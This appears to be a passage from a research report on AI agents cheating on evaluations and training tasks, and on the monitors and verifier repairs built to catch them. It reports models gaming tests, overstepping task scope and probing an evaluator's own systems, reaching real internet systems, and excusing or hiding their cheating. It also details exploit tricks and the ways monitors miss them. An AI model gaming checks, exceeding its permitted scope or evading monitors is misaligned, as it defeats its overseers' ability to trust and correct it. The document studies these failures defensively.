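Changing the prompt raised or lowered Llama's suspicion scores for everything, but it didn't make Llama much better at telling exploits from failures. Gemini was better at this. With its second prompt, it rated a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest failure with an inflated score about 80 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval is 66 to 93 percent, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

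Giving the monitors more evidence didn't always help. In these runs they received the full log and a computed list of changes, such as which orders the agent had removed. Gemini caught more exploits when it received only the log, 10 with the first prompt and 11 with the second.

The program with two rules did best largely because its rules match the definitions that Kezendirane used to label exploits. Its success shows that detecting a known exploit may not require a language model.

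Kezendirane also tested an exploit that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The agent added orders that nobody had assigned to it and completed them, which raised the share of orders marked complete. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 such runs and none of 25 more. In 16 of its 20 judgements on the first 5 runs, it accurately described what the agent had done but classed the run as unfinished work.

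When Llama saw the full log, it flagged all 25 of the later runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described things the agent had not done. When it also received the list of changes, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs. An evaluator who recorded only the verdicts on the full log would have ranked Llama far above Gemini at spotting new exploits.

These were scripted runs in a toy task, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small model, so stronger monitors may do better. But monitors have also excused exploits in larger tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) describes a manual check of 34 random transcripts for each judge model. Judges often mistook deliberately degraded code for poor engineering, even with a more specific prompt. They also too readily accepted transcripts in which the user had agreed with the agent.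 When judges were right, they had usually quoted specific code, such as a list of fixed answers.

For unfamiliar exploits, a monitor's description may therefore be more useful than its verdict. A person who read Gemini's accounts of the extra orders could have asked how the orders affected the score. In Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview's training, researchers similarly read model-written summaries.

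### What CAISI found in its own records

Late in 2025, CAISI used the group of LLM reviewers described earlier to search for exploits in transcripts it already had from ordinary evaluations.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 2 by o3 |
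| SWE-bench Verified | Fitted the code to the tests | 5 by o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench | Produced the required effect without the intended weakness | Several, by at least five models |

In CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through a specified weakness in its software. The verifier checks only for the result, such as a server that stops responding. On one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formed request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data. Different models got past the verifier on the same few tasks, which suggests those tasks were at fault. Comparing transcripts across models can reveal such faulty tasks, because an exploit seen in only one transcript might look like that model's odd choice.

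Attempted exploits failed much more often than they succeeded. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On tests where models had to break into a remote server, some removed the protections from their own copy of its code, which had no effect on the server.

The reviewers' errors often came from missing context. They had trouble working out from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI began giving them the result. CAISI also found that its own rules were unclear. Its Cybench prompt, for example, had never told models not to look up walkthroughs. Clearer rules reduced false alarms, and CAISI found other unclear rules by looking at cases where its reviewers disagreed. The search could still have missed exploits, and CAISI warns against treating its counts as firm facts about any model.

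The definition of cheating can affect a result as much as the quality of the monitor. This helps explain why CAISI found cheating in 0.3 percent of Cybench logs, while Kouremetis and colleagues found it in 37.1 percent of passes. CAISI counted only successful cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any web search that named the hacking competition, even if the agent found nothing useful and then solved the challenge honestly. The models had web tools, and the prompt in this part of the study did not forbid such searches. The higher figure therefore counts suspect passes, some of which may have been earned honestly.

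### The UK institute's study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a larger study in July 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models on tests of hacking ability, in which a model must find a flag inside a simulated environment and is allowed to attack only some systems. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task or breaks a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut, even if the attempt fails.

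An LLM monitor read each run and marked the actions it considered cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had already found. AISI does not report how often the monitor missed these examples, and it treats its figures as lower bounds. Each model made 475 runs, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) lists the cheating rates.

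| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of two to three percentage points. In that case, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The monitor may also miss some models' cheating more often than others', which could affect the comparison.

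The models searched the web for solutions, probed the test software for answers, and attacked systems that were not their target, including the one they were running on. A security alert revealed one attempt. AISI had misconfigured a test so that nobody could solve it, and a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

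A review after the run would have come too late to prevent harm in such a case. In August AISI reported a more serious incident, in which agents in a hacking test acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since begun to monitor evaluations while they run.

The July study also tested whether evaluators could detect cheating by asking the model. When AISI asked about runs with attempted cheating, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a real misunderstanding. In METR's tests, o3 disowned some of its exploits but reliably defended others. Such answers can help explain cheating that someone has already found, but evaluators can't use them to rule out cheating.

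The models' written reasoning also did not always reveal cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports from AISI's figures that Claude Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning for the relevant action in 87 percent of its cheating cases. That model decides when to write out its reasoning, so missing reasoning is not evidence of concealment. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent of cases. In other runs, models considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it.

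METR warns that rewarding a model for passing a monitor can teach it to avoid detection. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI that models are becoming harder to monitor (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

### What manual reading can guarantee

All of these methods eventually depend on a person who reads the transcript and decides whether it shows an exploit. This is easy when the agent says what it is doing. Otherwise, according to METR, the reader has to know the task well and study the code to tell a clever optimisation from a trick that works only in the test. METR warns that it might lose confidence in its own manual reviews.

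AISI says that people review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without being caught. This is good reason to believe that AISI has not counted known cheating as success, but it does not rule out cheating that the reviewers failed to recognise. AISI also warns that its methods may become less effective with more capable models, and that pressure to finish evaluations quickly may leave too little time for checking.

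AISI also does not explain how much of each transcript people read. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an earlier project in which its staff analysed 6,390 transcripts. Many transcripts from AISI's evaluations are dozens of printed pages long.

If people read closely only what a monitor flags, they cannot find the cheating it misses. The rates in the July study correspond to detected cheating in about 261 of 2,375 runs. If AISI's monitor missed one case in six, as the judges did in METR's and Gabor and colleagues' tests, and raised no false alarms, the true number would be about 313. That estimate covers only the kinds of cheating that people had already found when they measured the judges' errors.

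## Can models repair the flaws they find?

Models can repair many flawed verifiers, but only if someone tests each repair on both wrong and correct solutions. Without that check, a repair may leave the exploit working or make the verifier reject correct solutions. Even carefully checked repairs usually leave exploits that a stronger model can find.

### How the hacker-fixer loop works

The most developed method is the hacker-fixer loop that Zeng and colleagues published in October 2026. Many benchmarks run their tests in the workspace the agent has just used, so the agent can replace a program that the tests depend on. The loop first moves grading to a fresh sandbox and copies in only the files on a list. To draw up the initial list, it runs the reference solution and records which files change. This list is deliberately broad, and later repairs can shorten it.

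Each round then has six steps:

1. **Attack.** An attacker reads the task, the current verifier and the list of files. It has up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the work. If one passes, an LLM judge decides whether it was an exploit or a real solution.
2. **Patch.** A second model, the fixer, studies the exploit and some legitimate solutions. It can change the verifier, the agent's workspace or the list of files.
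3. **Review.** Another model rejects the patch if it removes a real check, hides the tests or changes what it means to complete the task.
4. **Replay.** The patched verifier grades a stock of known good solutions, and every one must pass.
5. **Fresh attempt.** A solver that has seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution tries the task. It must pass too, and its solution joins the stock.
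6. **Repeat.** If a patch fails a check, the fixer learns why and tries again. If it succeeds, the attacker starts on the new version.

The loop runs for at most 15 rounds. It can stop earlier if it has accepted at least one repair and the attacker then fails three times.

The fresh attempt can catch mistakes that the replay misses. In one task, the agent had to write a command-line program that classifies images. The fixer shortened the list of files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. A fresh solver then wrote a program that relied on a file no longer on the list, so its correct solution failed in the sandbox. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept its new checks on the images.

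### Results on 102 terminal tasks

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could protect tasks from stronger ones. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to harden 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that it could both solve and hack. Three stronger models then made three attempts at each task under each condition. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model and instruction | Original tasks | Separate grading only | After the loop |
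|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, attack | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attack | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attack with the verifier's code | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, honest attempt | 90.5% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
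| Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack with the verifier's code | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, honest attempt | 80.7% | 81.4% | 79.1% |

When Opus 5 attacked without the code, its success rate fell by 58 points, 40 of them due to separate grading. When it had the code, the loop produced nearly all of the improvement and separate grading almost none. The rate of honest solving changed by at most about two points for all three models.

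The remaining exploits are concentrated in a few tasks. Without the code, Opus 5 still hacked 18 of the 102 tasks at least once, and about two thirds of its attempts in those tasks succeeded. With the code, it hacked 73. So a developer who trained a model on all 102 tasks would still have some environments where an exploit is easy to find, especially if the model can read the scoring code, as o3 could in METR's RE-Bench.

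Three failed attacks also don't show that a task is safe. An attacker that succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts has a 51 percent chance of failing three times in a row. Zeng and colleagues' loop labels a task "robust" after three failed attacks, but they warn that the label is no guarantee.

The method also worked on two other collections, though less evenly. On 53 KernelBench tasks, where a model must write fast programs for graphics chips, Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 93.1 percent to zero without the code, but only from 98.1 to 81.1 percent with it. On 155 automatically generated SETA tasks, the rate fell from 90.1 to 35.1 percent without the code and from 98.9 to 74.2 percent with it. Honest solving on the SETA tasks dropped by 5 points for Opus 5 and 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these repairs probably blocked some legitimate solutions.

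Hardening the Terminal-Bench tasks cost about $1.45 each in model fees, although that estimate leaves out some of the judging and review.

### Why one repair is rarely enough

Collecting many exploits first and fixing them all at once would take less work than the full loop. Zeng and colleagues tried this, gathering up to 15 successful attacks per task before making a single repair. For Opus 5 with the verifier's code, they report 72.5 percent with the single repair and 63.1 percent with the full loop. But the repair behind the 72.5 percent figure skipped the checks on legitimate solutions, and honest solving fell to 83.0 percent. A fairer comparison would use the same checks for both methods.

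| Method | Checks on each patch | Attack success | Attack success with the verifier's code | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repair | No | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| One repair | Yes | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Repeated repair | No | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| Repeated repair | Yes | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

With the checks in place, repeated repair did 20 points better against an attacker that can read the verifier. But it also used six times as much computation, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from attacking each new version.

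Repetition helped with one task in the set, in which the agent must fix how Astropy works out which parts of a combined mathematical model are independent of one another. Separate grading at first copied the agent's whole project folder, including its tests, so an agent could submit tests that always passed. The fixer restricted the copy to the one file the agent had to change and added its own tests.

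The submitted file still had to run alongside those tests, so the attacker used it to replace a comparison function from NumPy, a numerical library, with one that did nothing. When the fixer wrote its own comparison function, the attacker's code traced which function had called it and overwrote the new function too. The fixer then put the comparisons directly into the tests. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. In response, the fixer had the verifier check the answers independently and confirm that every test had run.

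The single repair also added protected tests, but it kept the NumPy function that submitted code could replace. It was based only on attacks against the first version of the task, which could be hacked in easier ways. With access to the code, Opus 5 hacked the task in all three attempts after the single repair and in none after the repeated repairs.

Most of the protection against an attacker without the code came in the early rounds. Opus 5's success rate was 18.3 percent after two rounds, 13.1 percent after five and 12.1 percent after 15. When Opus 5 had the code, its success rate was still falling at the end, from 67.0 percent after ten rounds to 63.1 percent after 15. More rounds might have lowered it further, but the loop can repair only the flaws that its own attacker finds.

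A KernelBench task that shows that limit required the agent to speed up a program that averages numbers. The attacker learned to give correct results when the verifier checked them and zeros when it timed them, so the fixer made the verifier check the timed results as well. Every timed run had the same input, so the attacker then calculated the answer once and reused it. After the fixer supplied a new input for each run, three attacks failed and the loop stopped. But the verifier timed only the graphics chip, and Opus 5 later exploited this by moving the calculation to the computer's main processor.

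Zeng and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. When the attacker inside the loop could not read the verifier, Opus 5, given the code, still succeeded in 91.2 percent of attempts after hardening. A weak attacker evidently needs to read the verifier to find flaws that a stronger one would use. Removing all three checks on patches lowered the rate of honest solving to 71.2 percent. Removing only the replay lowered it to 87.6 percent, while removing only the review or only the fresh attempt did not lower it. The checks overlap, so this experiment can't show that each one is necessary.

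### Repairs that reject correct work

An earlier version of the loop, from June 2026, was worse at preserving legitimate solutions. Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to harden 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39 to 17 percent, but its honest success rate also fell, from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. In a task that required debugging a statistical model, the fixer added tests that compared part of the calculation with a reference. These tests stopped agents from faking success but also rejected some reasonable changes to the method.

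Their KernelBench experiment had a worse problem. To save money, they checked each patch only against the reference solution, which never used the standard function for loading custom graphics code. The fixer's defences disabled that function, and on the task they examined, the final verifier rejected every honest solution as well as every attack. They then ran another round of repair in which the fixer saw the rejected honest solutions. This raised honest success to 98 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, while still blocking every attack. An attack success rate of zero therefore means little unless the verifier also accepts a varied set of correct solutions.

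Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. The result looks the same as ordinary deletion from inside the test environment, so the task needs different infrastructure. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit when they paired BenchJack with a coding agent that repaired benchmarks. Three rounds of repair reduced successful attacks to nearly zero on benchmarks whose original design was good, but other flaws needed a redesign.

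### What happened when Rajan ran the repairs

Rajan tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 could write new tests for hackable SWE-bench Verified tasks. In some runs, a program then discarded any test that failed on the gold patch. An LLM judge read the remaining tests and voted three times on whether each one would block its target exploit. Rajan later ran the tests to see whether the judge was right.

Most of the new tests were faulty. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9 percent) failed. One test expected Django's "escape" function, which does the reverse, to turn coded characters back into ordinary text. Others imported code from the wrong place or passed the same argument twice.

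The judge said 92 times that a test would block an exploit. Rajan could settle 61 of these claims by running the code.

| What happened when Rajan ran the test | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Gold patch passed and exploit failed, as the judge said | 31 |
| Gold patch failed | 14 |
| Gold patch and exploit both passed | 16 |

The judge was right 51 percent of the time. In the runs that first discarded tests that the gold patch failed, it was right in 26 of 42 cases, or 62 percent. A test that the gold patch passes may still fail to catch the exploit.

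The result was worse for whole tasks. In the run without that first check, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. The June 2026 version of the paper, which relied on the judge, had reported nine of 11 tasks repaired.

Running the tests also exposed two errors in Rajan's own software, neither of which produced a warning. One set of repair runs read its exploits from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits were not the ones Rajan had confirmed. A separate program applied whatever parts of a patch would fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Eight tasks are too few to estimate how often such repairs succeed in general, and Sonnet 4 is much older than the models in Zeng and colleagues' study.

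The November 2026 version of Rajan's paper describes a pipeline that counts a repair only after running it. By then, Rajan had extended the search for wrong fixes to the rest of SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data and found 324. For 290 of them (90 percent), the pipeline produced a test that the gold patch passes and the wrong fix fails. In a sample of 384 rewarded attempts from an NVIDIA training set, Rajan found nine wrong fixes and obtained a valid test for each. Models alone judged which fixes were wrong.

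Rajan also reports a fix for each of the 23 hackable tasks in the SWE-bench Pro V2 sample, but this is true by definition because Rajan counted only exploits that an added test had caught. The figure of 290 out of 324 is more informative because the models had judged those fixes wrong by other means.

Even a valid test may block little beyond the patch it was written for, like a fourth test for the sorting function's lookup table. There is some evidence that Rajan's tests block more. Tests written for 12 wrong patches on the DeepSWE leaderboard also rejected 19 other submissions to the same tasks. Nobody has reviewed those 19, so they could be wrong patches that had gone unnoticed or correct ones that the tests wrongly reject.

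A repair can also depend on a decision that only a person who knows the field can make. Rajan repaired four of the five loose graders found in Terminal-Bench-Science. The fifth accepted a map with values 34 percent too high, and repairing it requires deciding how large an error the method may reasonably make.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Zeng and colleagues report that repair works well, while Rajan's first experiment suggests that it mostly fails. The two papers measure different stages. Rajan's 61.9 percent describes first drafts, while Zeng and colleagues' attack success rates describe only the versions that made it through their repair loop. A draft that rejected the gold patch would usually have failed the replay in that loop, and the fixer would have had to try again.

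Rajan and Zeng and colleagues also define success differently. Rajan calls a task repaired if the new tests block every known exploit and accept the gold patch. Zeng and colleagues run new attackers and new solvers on the repaired task and count how many of each pass.

| Invented result of a repair | Known exploits and the gold patch | New attackers and solvers |
|---|---|---|
| All three exploits fail, but a new one works in a third of attempts | Repaired | Attack success falls from 100% to 33% |
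| Two exploits fail, and new attackers don't find the third | Not repaired | Attack success falls to zero |
| All exploits fail, but so does a correct solution unlike the gold patch | Repaired | Honest success may fall |

Rajan's standard is strict about known exploits but doesn't cover new ones. The other standard covers new exploits, but only those that a particular model finds in three attempts, so a developer would want both results.

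The papers also use LLM judges differently. Rajan used a judge to predict the result of running a test. Zeng and colleagues ran the verifier, then used a judge to decide whether a passing attack was an exploit or a real solution. That judge can't count a blocked attack as a success, but it could mistake a subtle exploit for a real solution, which would make the measured attack success rate too low.

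### Repairs during training

A model in training may discover exploits that no attacker found beforehand. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026) therefore repaired environments while a model was training in them. They first showed a small model, Qwen3-4B, 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 exploits, then trained it on 256 coding projects with eight kinds of planted flaw. Whenever software detected a suspected exploit, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, repaired the project. In some runs, a repair that worked on one project was also applied to similar ones.

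The last column below gives the share of 120 new tasks that the trained model solved correctly at least once in eight attempts.

| Repairs | Projects repaired, of 256 | Exploits during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Before training, one project at a time | 9 | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Before training, shared between projects | 192 | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| During training, one project at a time | 81 | 0.30% | 44.2% |
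| During training, shared between projects | 256 | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Before training, the model exploited so few projects that there was little to repair, but sharing those few repairs across projects prevented almost all exploits. Repairing during training then added about five points on new tasks, which could be due to chance. Sharing probably helped so much because each kind of flaw appeared in 32 projects, and real training environments may have less in common.

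Lu and colleagues also tested 32 projects that had few tests but gave the model nothing to tamper with. In one task, programs had to compute the largest common divisor of two numbers derived from the input. The two example inputs were 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The model learned to return 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. The repair system found new inputs on which passing programs disagreed and used the reference solution to turn them into tests. It repaired 30 of the 32 projects, and exploits fell from 22.3 to 2.1 percent of attempts.

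False alarms did little harm in this system, because a suspected exploit kept its reward and only triggered an attempt at repair. A patch had to make the suspect program fail while known good solutions passed. If the suspect program was correct, no fair patch could do both. The detectors raised 448 false alarms in the two main runs, and the checks rejected every resulting patch.

A model that had learned to exploit flaws in its tasks kept the habit even after its training environments were repaired and no longer rewarded it. When Lu and colleagues started repairs halfway through training, the exploit rate in the training projects fell from 88.3 percent to zero within two steps. On new tasks with unrepaired flaws, however, the model still used exploits in 85.7 percent of attempts.

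### When the verifier is a learned reward model

Developers can retrain a learned reward model on exploits that an attacker has found, or leave it unchanged and train a second model to recognise when the reward model's scores are undeserved. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches.

An attacker and an auditor trained against each other while the reward model stayed fixed. The attacker earned more for answers that the reward model scored highly and the auditor accepted as genuine. The auditor received the numbers that the reward model computes internally just before it produces a score, not the text of the answers, and learned to distinguish answers that people had preferred from suspected exploits.

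Not every high-scoring answer from the attacker is an exploit, so the researchers needed a way to choose examples. For each prompt they already had one answer that people preferred and one that they rejected. They gave each of the attacker's answers a suspicion score,

S = (1 − C) · G.

G is the amount by which the attacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C is close to 1 when the attacker's answer and the preferred answer differ from the rejected one in the same way inside the reward model. Suppose the rejected answer scores 0.6, the preferred one 0.8 and the attacker's 0.9, so that G is 0.5. If C is 0.9, the attacker's answer looks like a real improvement and S is 0.05. If C is 0.2, the high score comes from something else and S is 0.4.

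The trained auditor then adjusts the reward when developers train another model. If R is the original reward and A the auditor's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the answer is genuine, the new reward is

R · A^γ,

where γ sets how severe the penalty is. With γ = 2, an answer with a reward of 0.9 keeps about 0.73 if the auditor is 90 percent confident in it, and only 0.04 if the auditor is 20 percent confident.

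Beigi and colleagues tried this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Behaviour | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when a user disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Games the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

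The auditor reduced helpfulness only slightly, to 78.6, compared with 79.2 after ordinary training, and the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 37.1 to 38.4 percent. The auditor also worked better than retraining the reward model on the attacker's answers. Even with the auditor, the model gamed coding tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

An auditor may not reliably recognise an unfamiliar kind of exploit. One trained on flattery could detect padded answers fairly well, and vice versa. But when the researchers trained an auditor on either of these and tested it on coding, or the reverse, it ranked a genuine answer above an exploit only 55 to 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The method also requires access to the reward model's internals, and its examples of good answers come mainly from human preferences. Beigi and colleagues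 checked those examples against other measures of quality, but where no such measure exists, the auditor may learn to accept the human raters' mistakes.

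## How should review and evaluation be designed when human time is short?

An exploit does the most damage in training when it is the only attempt at a task that passes. Developers who can't check every passing attempt can therefore get more from each check by starting with tasks where only one attempt passed.

### Checking the groups with the fewest passes

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a developer has two verifiers. One uses few resources and scores every attempt. The other is more reliable but uses too many resources to run on more than a fraction of the attempts that pass. The researchers study which passing attempts to send to the reliable verifier, and what reward to give an attempt that it exposes as an exploit.

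The training algorithm samples a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A pass stands out most when few others in the group pass. If k of K attempts pass and all the failures earn the same reward, the weight that training gives each pass is

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k)).

If only one attempt in a group of 16 passes, that pass has a weight of 3.75. Each pass has a weight of 1.68 if four attempts pass, 0.25 if 15 pass and zero if all 16 pass. Li and colleagues therefore check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they reach a set limit, such as a third of all passes.

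Li and colleagues give an exposed exploit a lower reward than a failure. If a pass earns a and a failure earns b, the exploit earns 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it. In their main experiment, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, so the exploit earns −2.5. The table shows the effect on a group with four exploits and 12 failures.

| Reward for each exploit | Group average | Exploits, relative to the average | Failures, relative to the average |
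|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (nobody checks) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (the penalty) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Treating the exploits as failures stops training from reinforcing them, but the larger penalty also makes training discourage them as strongly as it would otherwise have reinforced them.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems in an environment where an answer can supply its own test function. Training lasted 40 steps and started from a version of the model that already used exploits in 24.2 percent of attempts. The reliable verifier was each problem's real test suite.

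| Passes sent to the reliable verifier | Exploits in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |
| Groups in random order | 36.3% to 51.7% |
| Single passes at random | 45.6% to 55.8% |
| None | 53.4% |

Exploits almost disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs of the new method. The method also needed about half as many checks as either random method, partly because the budget was a share of all passes, and there were fewer passes once the exploits had gone.

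Choosing which groups to check first was not enough by itself to prevent exploits. When Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step but scored exploits as ordinary failures, 46.4 percent of late attempts were still exploits, compared with 0.04 percent under the larger penalty. The method also depends on how many passes are checked. Checking a fifth was enough, but with a tenth, the late exploit rate was still 40 to 45 percent. In a single run, checking a tenth was enough when the correction was stronger.

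The experiments used models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and training was short and began after exploits had become common. The reliable verifier was a program that could check everything, so the experiments do not test human review. People would struggle to replace it even at this scale. One run in the paper's second environment, an arithmetic task, used 1,498 checks in 40 steps, which would take a person about 125 hours at five minutes each. Li and colleagues warn that if the reliable verifier has blind spots, training will push the model towards them.

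This review order suits training better than evaluation. If all 16 attempts at a task use the same exploit, none stands out, and this method checks that group last. In a benchmark, the same group would earn a perfect score. An evaluator should probably check such groups early, since o3 used an exploit in every run of one of METR's tasks.

### Correcting the training update

A developer must also decide how training should use the results of the checks. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't reveal exploits, and their *projected audit correction* adds the missing information in four steps:

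1. Check some of the accepted answers and label each one as correct or as an exploit.
2. Work out which change to the model would most quickly make the known exploits less likely.
3. Remove the part of that change that would alter how fast the acceptance rate is rising.
4. Add the rest to the ordinary training update.

If g is the ordinary update and h is the direction that makes the known exploits more likely, the correction is

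−λ · (h − ((g · h) / (g · g)) · g),

where λ sets its strength. The correction leaves the growth of the acceptance rate unchanged. Every accepted answer is either correct or an exploit, so whatever the correction takes from exploits it gives to correct answers.

Moya and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that began wrongly but ended correctly, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 percent were correct when the researchers checked every accepted answer, and 95.2 percent when they checked a random quarter.

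Three quarters of the checks therefore added only two percentage points. But running only a quarter of the checks is not safe in general. This task was built around one exploit, copying the hint, so almost any sample of checks would reveal it. A real environment may contain a rare exploit that a quarter of the checks would miss. The theorem behind the method also assumes that the checks cover every exploit the model uses and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. In Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs, randomly checking a third of passes failed to suppress exploits, though those runs used a different correction and a harder task.

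### Preparing a test before anyone runs it

Preparation can save a lot of review, because one fault in a test can affect thousands of transcripts. In August 2026, after its models had reached the real internet during security tests, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to follow a set of practices when testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking.

Before a test, the evaluator should have the model being tested look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape. The model must stop and report if it gets out. People should supervise closely, and the trial should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends a long trial because evaluators may run a test thousands of times. If an escape succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a ten-attempt trial has a 1 percent chance of revealing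 it, but 1,000 runs of the test have a 63 percent chance of including at least one escape.

Evaluators should also confirm that every task can be solved. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish and may leave the permitted area. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had mostly been discussing tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

The prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and networks, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access when they did, and the company thinks the contradiction may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

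An instruction should also forbid only what the evaluator wants to forbid. NIST describes how CAISI rewrote its rules for CVE-Bench, a test in which a model attacks a server through a named weakness. The old prompt banned all further information about the weakness, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the software's source code. The new prompt allows the source code but not published analyses or attack code. It also warns that a model fails if it produces the required effect by any means other than the named weakness.

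Finally, Anthropic wants a monitor to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. The monitor should be told what is in scope, and should end the run and alert a person if the model goes outside it. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after evaluations, which is too late to prevent harm. Each run in Anthropic's own incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The UK institute, AISI, also discovered the incident it reported in August indirectly, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, according to its *Incident Report*.

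A live monitor requires human attention only when it raises an alarm, but false alarms can make a test impossible to run. Anthropic's standard hacking classifiers would have blocked three of the incidents the company studied, but it doesn't use them in security tests because they flag too much legitimate activity.

These practices mainly stop a model from going outside its test. None would reveal that a unit test accepts wrong answers. Finding that flaw requires an attacker that targets the verifier, as in the hacker-fixer loop.

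### What Anthropic's audits had missed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its models entered real systems. Before release, the company had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and could not be solved within its scope. Its audits were therefore unlikely to reveal this behavior.

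Anthropic has since added such tests. In one, the only solution lies outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into another organisation's system, in 82 percent of runs. The rates for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were 31 and 33 percent. Rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke this behaviour. The two newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

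The company is also adding runs with thousands of steps, tasks with several agents, and tasks that are impossible as specified. Evaluators know which tasks are impossible and use them to see whether the model stops. Some of Anthropic's training environments similarly block an ordinary task for a legitimate reason and reward the model only if it accepts failure.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early environments of this kind and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the environments a mistake. A difference within normal variation is weak evidence that two models behave alike, especially when the tests leave out the situations that matter.

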